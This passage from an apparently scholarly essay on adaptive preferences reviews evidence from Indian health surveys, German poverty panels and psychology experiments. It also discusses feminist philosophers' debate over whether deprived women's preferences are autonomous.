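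Sen's figures were old when he used them. According to his chart captions, the Indian illness reports date from the mid-1970s and the American ones from the mid-1980s, while the life expectancies are from the mid-1990s. But Srinivasan and colleagues found that the pattern persisted in national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014. Kerala consistently reported more illness than the national average, while Bihar, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh consistently reported less. They urge caution because the definition of illness changed between surveys. The earliest surveys counted people who were confined to bed or could not carry on their normal activities. Later ones counted any departure from a state of well-being, which leaves more to the respondent's judgment.

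Explanations other than better perception are also possible. Good medical care keeps alive people with chronic diseases who would have died in Bihar, so Kerala may really have more illness among the living. People who can easily see a doctor also have more chances to be diagnosed.

Another way to test Sen's idea is to compare individuals. If deprivation stops people noticing illness, we might expect the least educated to report the least of it. *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) found the opposite in three national surveys conducted between 1995 and 2004. The odds of reporting some illness were about 1.5 times as high for people without schooling as for more educated people. For sickness in the previous fifteen days, their odds were about 2.5 times those of people with education beyond secondary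 school. The researchers concluded that self-reports deserve more trust than they usually get. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness in the 2014 survey.

This shows that poor people do not under-report illness enough to reverse the true pattern, but they may still under-report it. If 40% of uneducated people and 15% of educated people were ill, and the uneducated noticed only half of their illnesses while the educated noticed all of theirs, surveys would record 20% and 15%. The uneducated would still report more illness. Results also differ from place to place. In a study of Kerala in 1995–96 that Srinivasan and colleagues summarise, people in the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report an illness than people in the lowest-spending households, perhaps because they could more easily get treatment.

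We can only measure unreported illness by checking the same people another way. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared self-reports with medical tests and found that people substantially underreported both high blood pressure and lung disease. But high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a person can miss it without having adapted to anything. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, compared older people's ratings of their own health with more objective signs of illness and disability. They found that the region where women lived affected how they perceived their health, which supports Sen's comparison of states more directly.

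Poor people might instead notice the same symptoms but mind them less. Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, tested this with 2,311 adults in five Indian states. Interviewers described a state of health, such as severe pain and moderate trouble walking, and asked people to imagine living in it for ten years. They then offered a shorter life in perfect health and varied its length until the person found the two equally good. Someone who found seven healthy years as good as the ten gave the condition a value of 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. If poor people had learned to mind illness less, they should have given the same descriptions higher values than richer people did.

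The values varied with age, religion and state of residence, but education and wealth were not among the factors that remained significant in the final analysis. People with ailments rated the same conditions as worse than healthy people did, the reverse of what adaptation to illness would predict. Jyani and colleagues conclude that differences in what people value don't explain India's inequalities in reported illness. That conclusion is too strong, because state of residence mattered and Sen's argument was largely about states. The study also left out 301 people who asked to withdraw because they had not understood the task, and if they had little schooling, they were some of the people it most needed to include.

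This evidence mostly concerns what people know and say about their bodies, which is a problem for Sen's wider argument. Like the fox who thinks the grapes are sour, a woman with anaemia who thinks that constant tiredness is normal has a false belief. A blood test could correct it, and she might be very unhappy about being tired. Sen accepts that a person who feels no pain has no pain. The Indian data are good evidence that illness can go unrecognised or unreported, but they don't show that deprived people feel content.

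### Aspirations and satisfaction over time

There is some evidence that disadvantage lowers aspirations. Robeyns describes work by Tania Burchardt on the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in a single week of that year. Burchardt found that the aspirations people expressed depended on their social background and experience. Past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. She regards this as an injustice because their choices vary so systematically with earlier disadvantage.

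It is harder to say that the teenagers wanted less. A teenager who leaves school at sixteen may value education highly but need a wage, or may judge correctly that employers will not reward someone from her background for two more years of study. In 2009 the economist David Clark reviewed research from poor countries and found only limited support for the idea that poor people adapt to their circumstances. He also warned that the evidence is often hard to interpret.

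*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016), a much larger study by a different Clark, looks at feelings. It uses a German survey that interviews the same people every year, with data on almost 54,000 people from 1985 to 2012, each of whom rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. The study counts people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. It compares each person's answers in poor years with their own answers in other years, so it doesn't matter if some people are more cheerful by temperament or tend to give higher scores.

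Poverty lowered satisfaction, and deeper poverty lowered it further. If d is the shortfall from the poverty line as a fraction of that line, then

loss of satisfaction = 0.138 + 0.429 × d.

For someone just under the poverty line, the loss is about 0.14 points, similar to the gain from getting married. At half the poverty line, d is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.35 points, roughly as much as people lose when they separate from a spouse.

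Clark and colleagues tested for adaptation by grouping 8,115 people's first observed spells of poverty by how long the person had been poor. If people got used to poverty, the loss should have shrunk towards zero over time, but it stayed between about 0.2 and 0.3 points and had not gone away after five years. The result held when the researchers allowed for changes in the depth of people's poverty, tried other poverty lines, and left out people who escaped poverty quickly.

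There were some exceptions. Women who had been poor for five years or more reported a smaller loss, but this result was due to those who were over sixty when they became poor. Many of them may have been recovering from a husband's death. People whose poverty began with unemployment or the loss of a partner also recovered somewhat, but a new job or fading grief could explain that.

An earlier study of the same German survey, by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues, found that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years. The two results are compatible because Di Tella's team looked at rises and falls at every level of income, and falls into poverty are probably a small minority of these. People may get used to a smaller salary but not to being poor.

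The German results are also some evidence against the suspicion that people change how they use the scale. If poor people had lowered their idea of what counts as a 7, their scores would have drifted back up even if they felt no better. Clark and colleagues saw no such drift, so there was little sign that people had come to feel better or had lowered their standards. But a family's scores might also have stayed flat if its expectations fell while its savings ran out and its debts grew, because the two effects could have cancelled out.

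A more serious limitation is that the study excludes spells of poverty that were already under way when a person joined the survey, because the researchers have to see a spell begin to know how long it has lasted. Someone who is poor in every year also has no better years to compare with. The people in the analysis had therefore generally known something better, as the paralysed woman had once been able to walk. Sen was writing about people who, like the labourer with his books, had never had what they lacked, so a study of five-year spells of poverty in Germany is weak evidence about lifelong poverty in Bihar.

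Comparisons between countries include people who have always been poor, though the evidence is cruder. Clark and colleagues note that surveys regularly find higher average satisfaction in richer countries, and among richer people within each country. If people who had always been poor adapted completely, these gaps should be close to zero, so complete adaptation looks unlikely even for them. Partial adaptation is still possible, and would be enough to make a measure of happiness understate what the poorest people lack.

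On this evidence, Sen's argument is stronger against measures of satisfied desire than against measures of happiness. People who expect little may ask for little, and a government that counts only their requests will give them less than it should. But if they are still unhappy, they have resigned themselves to what they have rather than come to prefer it, and a government that asked how satisfied they were would learn at least part of what was wrong.

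## The dispute over calling deprived women's preferences adaptive

Many of the best-known examples of adaptive preference are poor women in India who put up with bad treatment without protest. Sen and Nussbaum think deprivation has limited what these women want. Their critics reply that a woman may put up with something because she has no better choice, and that outsiders who miss this think she is foolish.

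Postcolonial feminists, who study how the legacy of empire affects views of women in formerly colonised countries, have made this complaint for decades. *Transnational Feminisms, Nonideal Theory, and "Other" Women's Power* (Khader, 2017) says they accuse Western feminists of seeing such women only as victims or "dupes of patriarchy", women who have absorbed the values of a male-dominated society so completely that they oppress themselves. Khader describes an American audience at Sondra Hale's paper on women in Sudan. Hale had evidence that Sudanese women did well in employment and political representation in the 1960s, but the audience could think only about genital cutting.

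Khader denies that the complaint is a demand to stop criticising other cultures, although some Western feminists took it as one. People can ask whether a custom makes women's lives worse, and how to change it, without first deciding whose culture is best.

### Bargaining with patriarchy

Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, contrasts the dupe with another imaginary figure, the "prisoner of patriarchy", who submits to everything against her will. A prisoner would veil only because she must, while a dupe would veil because she approves of everything about it. Narayan thinks most real women are neither. Her example is the Pirzada women of India, who belong to a Sufi Muslim community, live largely in seclusion and wear the burqa in public. They complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and they joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They also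 know that seclusion has deprived them of schooling and kept them ignorant of much that happens around them.

But they also have reasons to veil. Many regard the burqa as part of who they are. It signals modesty and, as they see it, a higher standing than that of other Muslim women. A woman who wears it can go out in her old housework clothes, or go to the cinema after telling her husband she is going to the bazaar. Khader (2020) points out in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that some also depend on income from a shrine that would lose business if they stopped veiling.

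Narayan calls this "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase that Khader credits to Kandiyoti. The woman faces a bundle of things she wants and things she doesn't, and she lacks the power to accept only the things she wants. She is still making a choice when she accepts the bundle, but that doesn't show she likes everything in it. Narayan knew women in India who accepted an arranged marriage under strong pressure, and judged that some of them understood very well what they were agreeing to.

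Bargaining explains why a woman veils, given what she cares about, but not how she came to care about it. If she veils to protect the shrine's income, she is bargaining. If she veils because uncovered women seem indecent to her, she may have come to think so because no other way of living was open to her. The same woman could be bargaining over one part of a custom and have adapted to another. Narayan also suggests that people may recognize blatant oppression more easily than subtle oppression. If so, a woman in seclusion may understand her own compromises better than a woman elsewhere who believes she wears makeup purely for herself.

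Narayan is mainly concerned with what the state may force people to do. For that purpose, she would count any normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person has a serious cognitive or emotional impairment or is literally coerced, even if the person is under heavy social pressure and finds only one option morally acceptable. Narayan asks American readers to imagine police chasing women who wear makeup, manhandling them and scrubbing their faces. She thinks forcing women to unveil is no better, though she supports giving them more education, jobs and legal protection.

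The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* objects that such a thin standard overlooks the complex ways oppression affects people's ability to direct their own lives. This is a good objection to the standard as a complete theory of autonomy, but a much weaker one to the standard as a limit on what the police may do. A government can let a woman wear a veil without treating her choice as evidence that veiling is good for her.

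### Wanting better all along

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, applies a similar argument to poverty, and uses it to defend the view that people are better off when they get what they prefer. For Baber, a desire is a felt craving, which may fade when there is no hope of satisfying it. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. After years of dieting, for example, Baber no longer craves cheese but would happily go back to it if it weren't fattening.

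One of the women Nussbaum describes is Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and didn't promote them. She neither protested nor wasted energy on being upset. Nussbaum thought she seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. Baber suggests that she had this ranking, from best to worst:

1. A better job, without frustration.
2. Her current job, without frustration.
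3. Her current job, with frustration.

She couldn't get a better job, so the best she could do was keep the one she had and not dwell on it. She would still have taken a better one if offered.

Another of Nussbaum's subjects, Vasanti, expected to be destitute if she left her husband, so she stayed for years even though he beat her. Her family then took her back, contrary to custom, and she left him. She had preferred a home with beatings to life on the street, but she had never preferred being beaten to not being beaten. She had also been wrong about which options she had.

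The third example is a group of women in the state of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concludes that the programme challenged entrenched preferences. Baber doubts that the women would ever have said they disliked clean water, and thinks they had reasonably assumed that protest was useless until they learned that it might work.

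Baber's example of a real change of preference is the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm that gave Stockholm syndrome its name. Kristin Ehnmark, one of the hostages, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers, and later said that the experience had changed her values. Unlike Nussbaum's subjects, who took better options when they got them, the hostages did not take the chance to escape.

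This contrast proves less than Baber thinks. Elster would expect the fox to want the grapes again once they were within reach, so we should also expect a woman whose preference had adapted to take a better option once she had one. Elster would say that her preference changed and then changed back, while Baber would say that it never changed. They disagree partly about what "preference" means. If a woman's preference is whatever she would choose with full information, then anyone who would choose an alternative once she knew the facts already prefers it, which makes adaptive preferences rare by definition.

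An official who feels sure that a woman would choose differently if she knew more could also abuse the definition by claiming to give her what she already prefers. For Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh, we have better evidence than an official's confidence, because we know what they did when their options improved. Baber's view of Jayamma is a guess, though a sensible one.

Surveys about wife-beating are harder to interpret. In 19 countries, at least a third of women agreed that a husband may sometimes be justified in beating his wife, and in Rwanda the figure was 96%. Baber suggests that many of these women were only reporting the local rules, because people who have never met a different moral code may not distinguish what their community permits from what is right. Approval then fell quickly in several countries, including Nigeria, where it went from 44% of women in 2003 to 21% in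 2013, and Benin, where it went from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Education beyond primary school and household wealth were the most consistent predictors that a woman would reject the practice. These patterns fit Baber's view that women learned about other ways of living, but they fit equally well with the view that their own values changed. The women were also explicitly asked for their own opinions, so at least some of them probably thought husbands had this right.

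### The woman who eats last and least

Khader agrees that outsiders often mistake a bargain for a preference, but she thinks that some deprived people do come to want what harms them. She describes a woman in a very patriarchal society who eats less than she needs so that her husband and children can have more. As Pettigrew tells it, there is plenty of food for everyone, but the others eat more than they need while she becomes malnourished. She values her sacrifice and defends it when questioned.

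In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader calls some preferences "inappropriately adaptive". Her definition, as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, has three conditions. The preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing, meaning a minimally good human life; the person must have formed it in conditions that don't support such a life; and we must believe that she might change it if she examined it critically and experienced better conditions.

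The woman who eats last seems to meet all three conditions. If someone came to like quinoa because the shop had run out of rice, that taste would be adaptive in the neutral sense, but it wouldn't meet the first condition. Khader also avoids saying that bad circumstances cause the woman's preference, because she doesn't want to portray her as a mere victim of them.

Khader describes three mistakes that an outsider needs to rule out before applying the definition. The first is to treat a problem with the woman's options as a problem with her mind. She may eat little because her mother-in-law is watching. The second is to overlook a trade-off between different parts of a good life. Khader's example is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband, despite the risk of HIV, because angering him by refusing would mean losing her income and physical safety. The woman who eats last may likewise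 be giving up food to keep her place in the household. The third is to confuse an unfamiliar way of living with a bad one, as a visitor might by mistaking a religious fast for starvation.

Khader calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because, like objective list theories, it treats some things, such as having enough to eat, as good for everyone. It is deliberative because outsiders start with only a vague idea of these goods and work out the details with the people they hope to help. A health worker would have to ask the woman why she eats last and what would happen if she stopped. If her husband would beat her, there is nothing wrong with her preference, and help should go towards making her safer. If she thinks women need very little food, information might help. If feeding her family gives her life meaning, the two of them could look for a way for her to keep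 doing that and still eat enough herself.

A conversation like this may still end with the woman wanting to eat least. Khader admits that some people do not prefer to flourish, and that they are difficult cases for her theory. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) criticises the usual assumption that people will move towards flourishing once nobody imposes anything on them. This is a problem for Khader's third condition, which depends on what "we" believe would happen. A health worker who is too optimistic could classify a woman's preference as inappropriately adaptive when nothing would change it. It is safer to test whether the preference would change than to act on the belief that it would.

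### Why Khader won't say that she lacks autonomy

Khader rejects the view that the woman who eats last is not really directing her own life, partly because people with such preferences usually neglect their own good in some ways but not others. A woman who goes hungry for her husband's sake may still hide money from him or fight to keep her daughter in school. Khader thinks Sen and Nussbaum overlook this when they suggest that deprived people generally fail to want what is good for them. Outsiders who notice where a woman already stands up for herself can build on it.

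Khader's other reasons are political. We normally let people run their own lives because we regard them as autonomous. If oppression makes people less autonomous, oppressed women have less claim to make their own decisions than the men who oppress them. Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* gives the example of a teenage girl who leaves school and accepts her parents' choice of husband, because girls who finish school can't find decent jobs. Officials who decide she isn't autonomous have little reason to ask why she is leaving. They may try to raise her aspirations when what she lacks is a job, or prevent the marriage and leave her poorer.

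She also compares a girl who grows up believing that women shouldn't earn money with a boy who grows up believing that he must. Both have absorbed what their society taught them, so it seems strange to say that only the girl lacks autonomy, even if her belief does her more harm.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Khader infers that a claim is false because saying it does harm. Telling women that their preferences aren't autonomous may be harmful, but this doesn't make the preferences autonomous. Khader has since given what amounts to a reply. Because feminists have conflicting intuitions about who is autonomous, she recommends that they choose the concept of autonomy that best serves their purposes, which include limiting paternalism. This is reasonable if the question is whom officials may overrule, but it doesn't tell us how far to believe the woman when she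 says that eating last is good for her.

Ordinary people seem closer to Khader than to the philosophers who find these women irrational or unfree. *Adaptive Preferences*, an empirical study of these feminist theories, asked people about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often thought that her attitudes had adapted to her situation, but they also tended to see those attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Changing the cultural setting made no difference, so the study doesn't support the suspicion that people are quicker to see foreign women as dupes. But respondents showed some tendency to blame the woman. If people blame her because they think she chose freely, then insisting on her autonomy also has a drawback.

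### Injustice in a preference's history

Other philosophers think that the woman who eats last does lack some autonomy and have tried to explain why without insulting her. Natalie Stoljar, who calls this an "autonomy deficit", at first argued that women aren't autonomous when they act on oppressive norms they have internalised, such as the belief that having children matters more than an education. She later argued that autonomy requires the freedom to act against such norms. On this view, a woman whose family would punish her for taking a full share of food lacks autonomy, however much she loves feeding them. But so does a woman who hates eating last and does it only to avoid punishment, even though her preferences have not adapted.

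Rosa Terlazzo instead judges a preference by how good the person's options were when it formed. If a girl has no decent alternative to serving her brothers, her wish to serve them is suspect, though the same wish might be fine in someone who grew up with better options. On this view, the fault lies in the situation others put the girl in.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, also judges a preference's history by a moral standard, but he looks for injustice. He distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Sovereignty means having the last word about one's own life. The woman who eats last may well have it, and forcing her to eat would take it away. Nonalienation, as he calls the second kind, means living by deep commitments that are one's own. Enoch thinks she lacks it because her commitment to eating last isn't really hers.

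Enoch can't show that a deprived woman's preference is nonautonomous by pointing to conflict within her. If she wholeheartedly approves of the preference, this may only show how deeply oppression has affected her. He doesn't think the content of the preference settles the matter either. A woman might go hungry for her husband purely out of love, in a society that neither expected nor encouraged it, and Enoch sees no failure of autonomy there. He concludes that the difference must lie in how the preference formed. On his account, a preference is nonautonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way.

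The fox's preference passes this test, because nobody wronged him by putting the grapes out of reach. If someone had taken away grapes that he had a right to and could easily reach, his new dislike of grapes would not be autonomous.

Enoch includes the words "in the appropriate way" to handle cases like this one. Kidnappers hold a man for years in a room with a piano and not much else. He comes to love playing and continues after his release. His love of the piano would not exist without the injustice, but it seems to be his own. Enoch explains this by saying that the injustice is incidental to how the man came to love the piano. Enoch admits that he can't state the condition precisely.

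Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A preference is less autonomous if the injustice behind it was more serious or did more to shape it. A person can also make such a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

Enoch doesn't count bargains as adaptive preferences, as Narayan and Baber would want. A woman in a polygamous Mormon community may become a man's third wife because her other options are worse. If she would have preferred a marriage between two people, her preferences haven't adapted, and taking away her best remaining option would add insult to injury. Her consent to this marriage over her other options is also not consent to having only those options.

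Enoch argues that if injustice shaped a woman's preferences, the usual reason for leaving her alone, that her choices express her own commitments, becomes weaker or disappears. He calls this conclusion dangerous. It is still not a reason to interfere. Intervention often fails or does harm, and outsiders find it very hard to tell whether a woman has adapted or is bargaining. In practice, Enoch and Khader would both tell a health worker to be cautious. They disagree about cases where everyone knows injustice produced the woman's preference. Khader would still give weight to her wish because it is her own, and Enoch would not.

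### Pettigrew's objections

Pettigrew offers a counterexample to Enoch's condition. A gay man in a severely homophobic society values self-sufficiency. He realises that he can't stop street attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time, their work together becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Even if he could now end the homophobia single-handedly, he would rather do it with them. His preference is adaptive, and the oppression he faces led directly to it, but it is hard to deny that it is his own.

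Enoch could reply that the activist has made the preference his own, since he knows exactly how he came to have it. Or Enoch could say that injustice did not shape it "in the appropriate way", as with the piano. Both replies are plausible, but the second depends heavily on the quoted phrase. Unless we can say in advance which ways are appropriate, we can use the phrase to dismiss any counterexample.

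Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's account threatens to be circular. A society might offer women roles that involve caring for others and men roles that reward self-interest. Women there grow up somewhat altruistic and men somewhat self-centred, and everyone gets the kind of life they have come to want. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether these satisfied preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is oppressive.

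Enoch partly anticipates the charge of circularity. He requires that we be able to describe the injustice without mentioning the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. We can often do so. We can object to a law that keeps women out of most jobs, or to a family that feeds its sons before its daughters, without asking what those women and girls came to want. The test is circular only for someone who judges a society entirely by whether people's preferences are satisfied. Enoch can avoid this by using a standard of justice that doesn't depend on preferences, such as Nussbaum's list of capabilities. But then his test for autonomy is only as well justified as that standard, which the Mormon community in his example may not accept.

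### Holt and the role of attention

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew returns to the problem and asks why some preferences formed under unjust pressure can make consent effective while others can't. Suppose you admire an ornament in a woman's house and she offers it to you. If she is so generous only because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself, it seems wrong to take it. Similarly, a surgeon might hesitate to perform a risky operation on a patient who wants it because everyone around him has always taught him that a life without work is worthless.

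Holt, by comparison, has never wanted children. Society penalises childless people in many ways, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt reluctantly agrees to have a child. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem like a way to bond. Correcting the child's behaviour, which used to seem authoritarian, now seems to help the child discover who they are. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, this consent is fully effective.

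In Pettigrew's explanation, Holt formed the new preference by attending to its object. Pettigrew compares Holt to a woman in the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's work who thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar, reflects on her more carefully, and comes to see her as refreshingly simple. Threats leave people little room to decide for themselves what to value, while one-sided information leaves them room but deprives them of other ways of thinking. But someone forced by injustice into long contact with a thing can still make up their own mind about it.

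This also helps to explain the cases Enoch found difficult. The kidnapped man had years to discover what is good about playing the piano, and the activist found out what working with the group was like. The paralysed woman has had five years to attend to her new life, but the labourer has had no experience of reading.

The proposal is harder to apply to the woman who eats last. She has paid close attention to feeding her family every day for years, and may have come to see her hunger as a form of love. Pettigrew could say that fear of punishment or her upbringing explains this better than attention does. But people's existing ideas shape what they notice. If her society taught her to admire self-denying wives, she may only find more to admire by paying close attention. The same could be true of Holt, who lives in a society that praises parents and pities people without children.

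The Stockholm hostages raise a similar problem. Ehnmark spent days in a vault with the robbers and came to see them differently. She stayed friendly with one of them long after any danger had passed, which is some evidence that she found something to like in him. But while he was holding her captive, she also had an urgent reason to like him. Attention and self-protection can both shape a preference, and we can't tell from the preference how much each contributed.

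Attention also doesn't remove the earlier worry about people who would give the same answer whichever life was better. Holt can't give the child back, so has a strong motive to find things to like. Holt's enthusiasm is good evidence about parenthood only if the same careful attention could have led Holt to find it as tedious as expected.

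## Laboratory experiments on coming to like what cannot be changed

Aesop's fox and the philosophers' examples of Amy, Holt and the wife who washes the dishes are all invented. To test whether real people turn against what they can't have, psychologists close off an option for some people, leave it open for others, and compare how much the two groups like it. If they assign people to the groups at random, a difference in liking is unlikely to come from earlier differences between the people. Elster's mechanism predicts that those who lost the option will think less of it.

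Psychologists often explain such changes by cognitive dissonance, which Festinger proposed in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort of having thoughts that don't fit together, such as "I took this job" and "the other job was better". Since people can't easily undo the choice, they may ease the discomfort by deciding that the other job wasn't so good after all. The theory fits people who have made a choice better than it fits the fox, who didn't choose to go without the grapes.

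### Final and reversible choices

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether people like a thing more when they cannot exchange it. They taught Harvard students to print black-and-white photographs. Each student made two large prints of scenes that meant something to them and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, while others knew that their choice was final. In the main comparison, the 13 students with a final choice came to favour the print they had kept more over the following days than the 12 with a reversible choice did (r = .45, so finality accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how preferences changed). Another 30 students only predicted how they would feel, and expected finality to make no difference.

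These students knew before choosing whether they could change their minds, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. In a second experiment, people ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites. They learned whether the choice was final only after making it. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 people with a final choice had moved their poster up by about 0.7 of a place on average, while the 15 who could still swap had barely moved theirs (r = .37). When Gilbert and Ebert described the two versions to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the group that could swap.

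In the photography study, the chance to swap prints ended on the fifth day, but the gap between the groups was still there on about the eleventh. If finality alone made people like their prints, the students who had been able to swap should have started to catch up once they no longer could. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people who spend days looking for faults may be left with a lasting impression of them.

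### Likely, certain and already in force

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party, taken just before the American presidential election of 2000. The researchers led different people to think that Bush or Gore was more or less likely to win, and asked how desirable each result would be. Partisans rated a candidate as more desirable when his chances looked better, even if they opposed him. A Democrat who expected Bush to win therefore thought a little better of Bush and a little worse of Gore. People adjusted their ratings only if they cared about the outcome.

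Other research suggests the opposite reaction, which psychologists call reactance. In a classic experiment, people found a record much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people accept a restriction when it is certain and resist it when it isn't. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some students also read that the lower limits would definitely come into force, and others read that the limits would come into force if officials voted for them, which was likely. Compared with students who read only the experts' view, those told the limits were certain were more favourable towards them (β = 0.26, a standardised effect where 0 means no difference). Those told the limits were likely were less favourable (β = −0.18, just short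 of statistical significance). The effects were larger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40), and there was no clear effect among people who rarely drove.

To test whether the students had just assumed that a law certain to pass must be a good one, Laurin and colleagues told 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. If the ban was certain, people who read about the United States said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them than people who read about India did. If the American ban had even a small chance of failing, they said it mattered more. Assuming that the law was good should have had the same effect whichever country people read about.

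The two sets of results are not fully consistent. Kay's partisans warmed to a candidate who was merely likely to win, whereas a likely ban made Laurin's drivers more hostile, possibly because it threatened something they were used to doing themselves. In any case, a person who still has some hope of getting an option may have a distorted opinion of it. If a doctor offered the paralysed woman a small chance of a cure, she might start to think less of her present life without having learned anything new about it.

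Laurin later studied real changes in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, 29 people in San Francisco gave their views the day before a ban on selling plastic water bottles, and 50 gave theirs the week after. The later group viewed the ban more favourably. But the groups were small and made up of different people. The later group may also have favoured the ban more because they had learned it was only a minor nuisance, not because they were rationalizing something they couldn't change.

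A survey of smokers in Ontario deals better with that problem. Before the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did there. Laurin asked 127 of them again just before the ban and another 121 just after it. The first group's estimates changed little, while the second group's fell, as if they had less to lose. They can't have learned anything new about where they used to smoke from two days under the new law, but they may have become less willing to admit to smoking in places where it was now illegal.

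Laurin also questioned 621 Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Afterwards, nearly twice as many had become more favourable to him as less favourable. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that the shift appeared whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion. This counts against learning as the explanation, although people don't always notice what has influenced them. The study also had no comparison group in a country where he had not taken office.

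A preference for existing rules can also last far longer than a few days. In *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, Hamrak and Simonovits (2026) used survey data from 5,053 people and found that support for keeping legal drugs legal was about 39 points higher than support for allowing invented drugs with matching properties. Support for allowing illegal drugs was about 13 points lower than for their invented counterparts. Information about harm reduced the gap for legal drugs by about 18 points, so part of that gap seems to come from not knowing or not thinking about the risks. Some of the rest may come from learning through experience, since many people have lived with alcohol all their lives but can have no experience of an invented drug.

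### Devaluing a prize after failing

In *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020) tested whether people value a goal less after failing at it, as the fox does with the grapes in the fable. They ran six experiments with 1,304 people in total. In five, they randomly assigned people to receive good or poor feedback on a practice trial of a cognitive test. The other experiment used feedback on academic performance. People who had received poor feedback placed less value on succeeding in future.

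Since the feedback was random, the two groups should have started out equally able and keen. The people who had "failed" still had a chance to do well, so they were devaluing something they might yet get. Laurin's drivers did the reverse when they had a chance of escaping the new speed limit. Failure may differ from a restriction because it reflects badly on people, who can protect their pride by deciding the test doesn't matter. If so, sour grapes can come from wounded pride as well as hopelessness, even when the option is still open.

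### When a choice only reveals a preference

Much of the older evidence comes from the free-choice experiment, which Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down. For half a century, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing a thing makes people like it more. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the same pattern can appear even when nobody's liking has changed.

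Suppose a man's real liking for poster A is 6.5 out of 10 and for poster B is 7.5. His ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, and the first time he happens to give both posters a 7. When he has to choose, he will probably take B because he already likes it more. When he rates the posters again, his ratings will on average be close to 6.5 and 7.5. The gap will have grown from 0 to about 1 because his first ratings missed the difference, but it will look as though choosing B made him like it more.

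The same mistake affected a study of four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom. The children chose between two items, A and B, that they had rated equally, and then between the rejected item and a third, C, with the same rating. Children who had turned down B chose it over C only 37% of the time, as if rejecting it had put them off. But the right figure for comparison is not 50%. A child who prefers A to B must have one of three rankings:

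- A, B, C
- A, C, B
- C, A, B

B ranks above C in only one of these rankings. If they are equally common, about 33% of the children should choose B even with no change in what they like.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked people to rank 15 art prints twice. Everyone also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them between the two rankings and half after both. A choice made after both rankings can't have affected them, but in the first experiment, with 80 people, the chosen and rejected prints still moved apart by 1.75 places when the choice came last, compared with 2.20 when it came in the middle. That difference was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 0.94 places when the choice came last and 1.94 when it came in the middle (p = .06), so about half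 of the apparent change in that experiment had nothing to do with choosing.

Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found that the proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be recovered in a particular case. This error doesn't affect the results for people who chose last.

Another solution is to use a choice that can't reveal an existing preference. Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to pick one. The screen showed only nonsense letters, yet people later rated the destination they thought they had picked more highly. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four experiments that used controls like these. The average effect was d = 0.26, or about a quarter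 of a standard deviation between the groups. An earlier review had put it at 0.61. With an effect of 0.26, a random person who had made a real choice would show more change than a random person from the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

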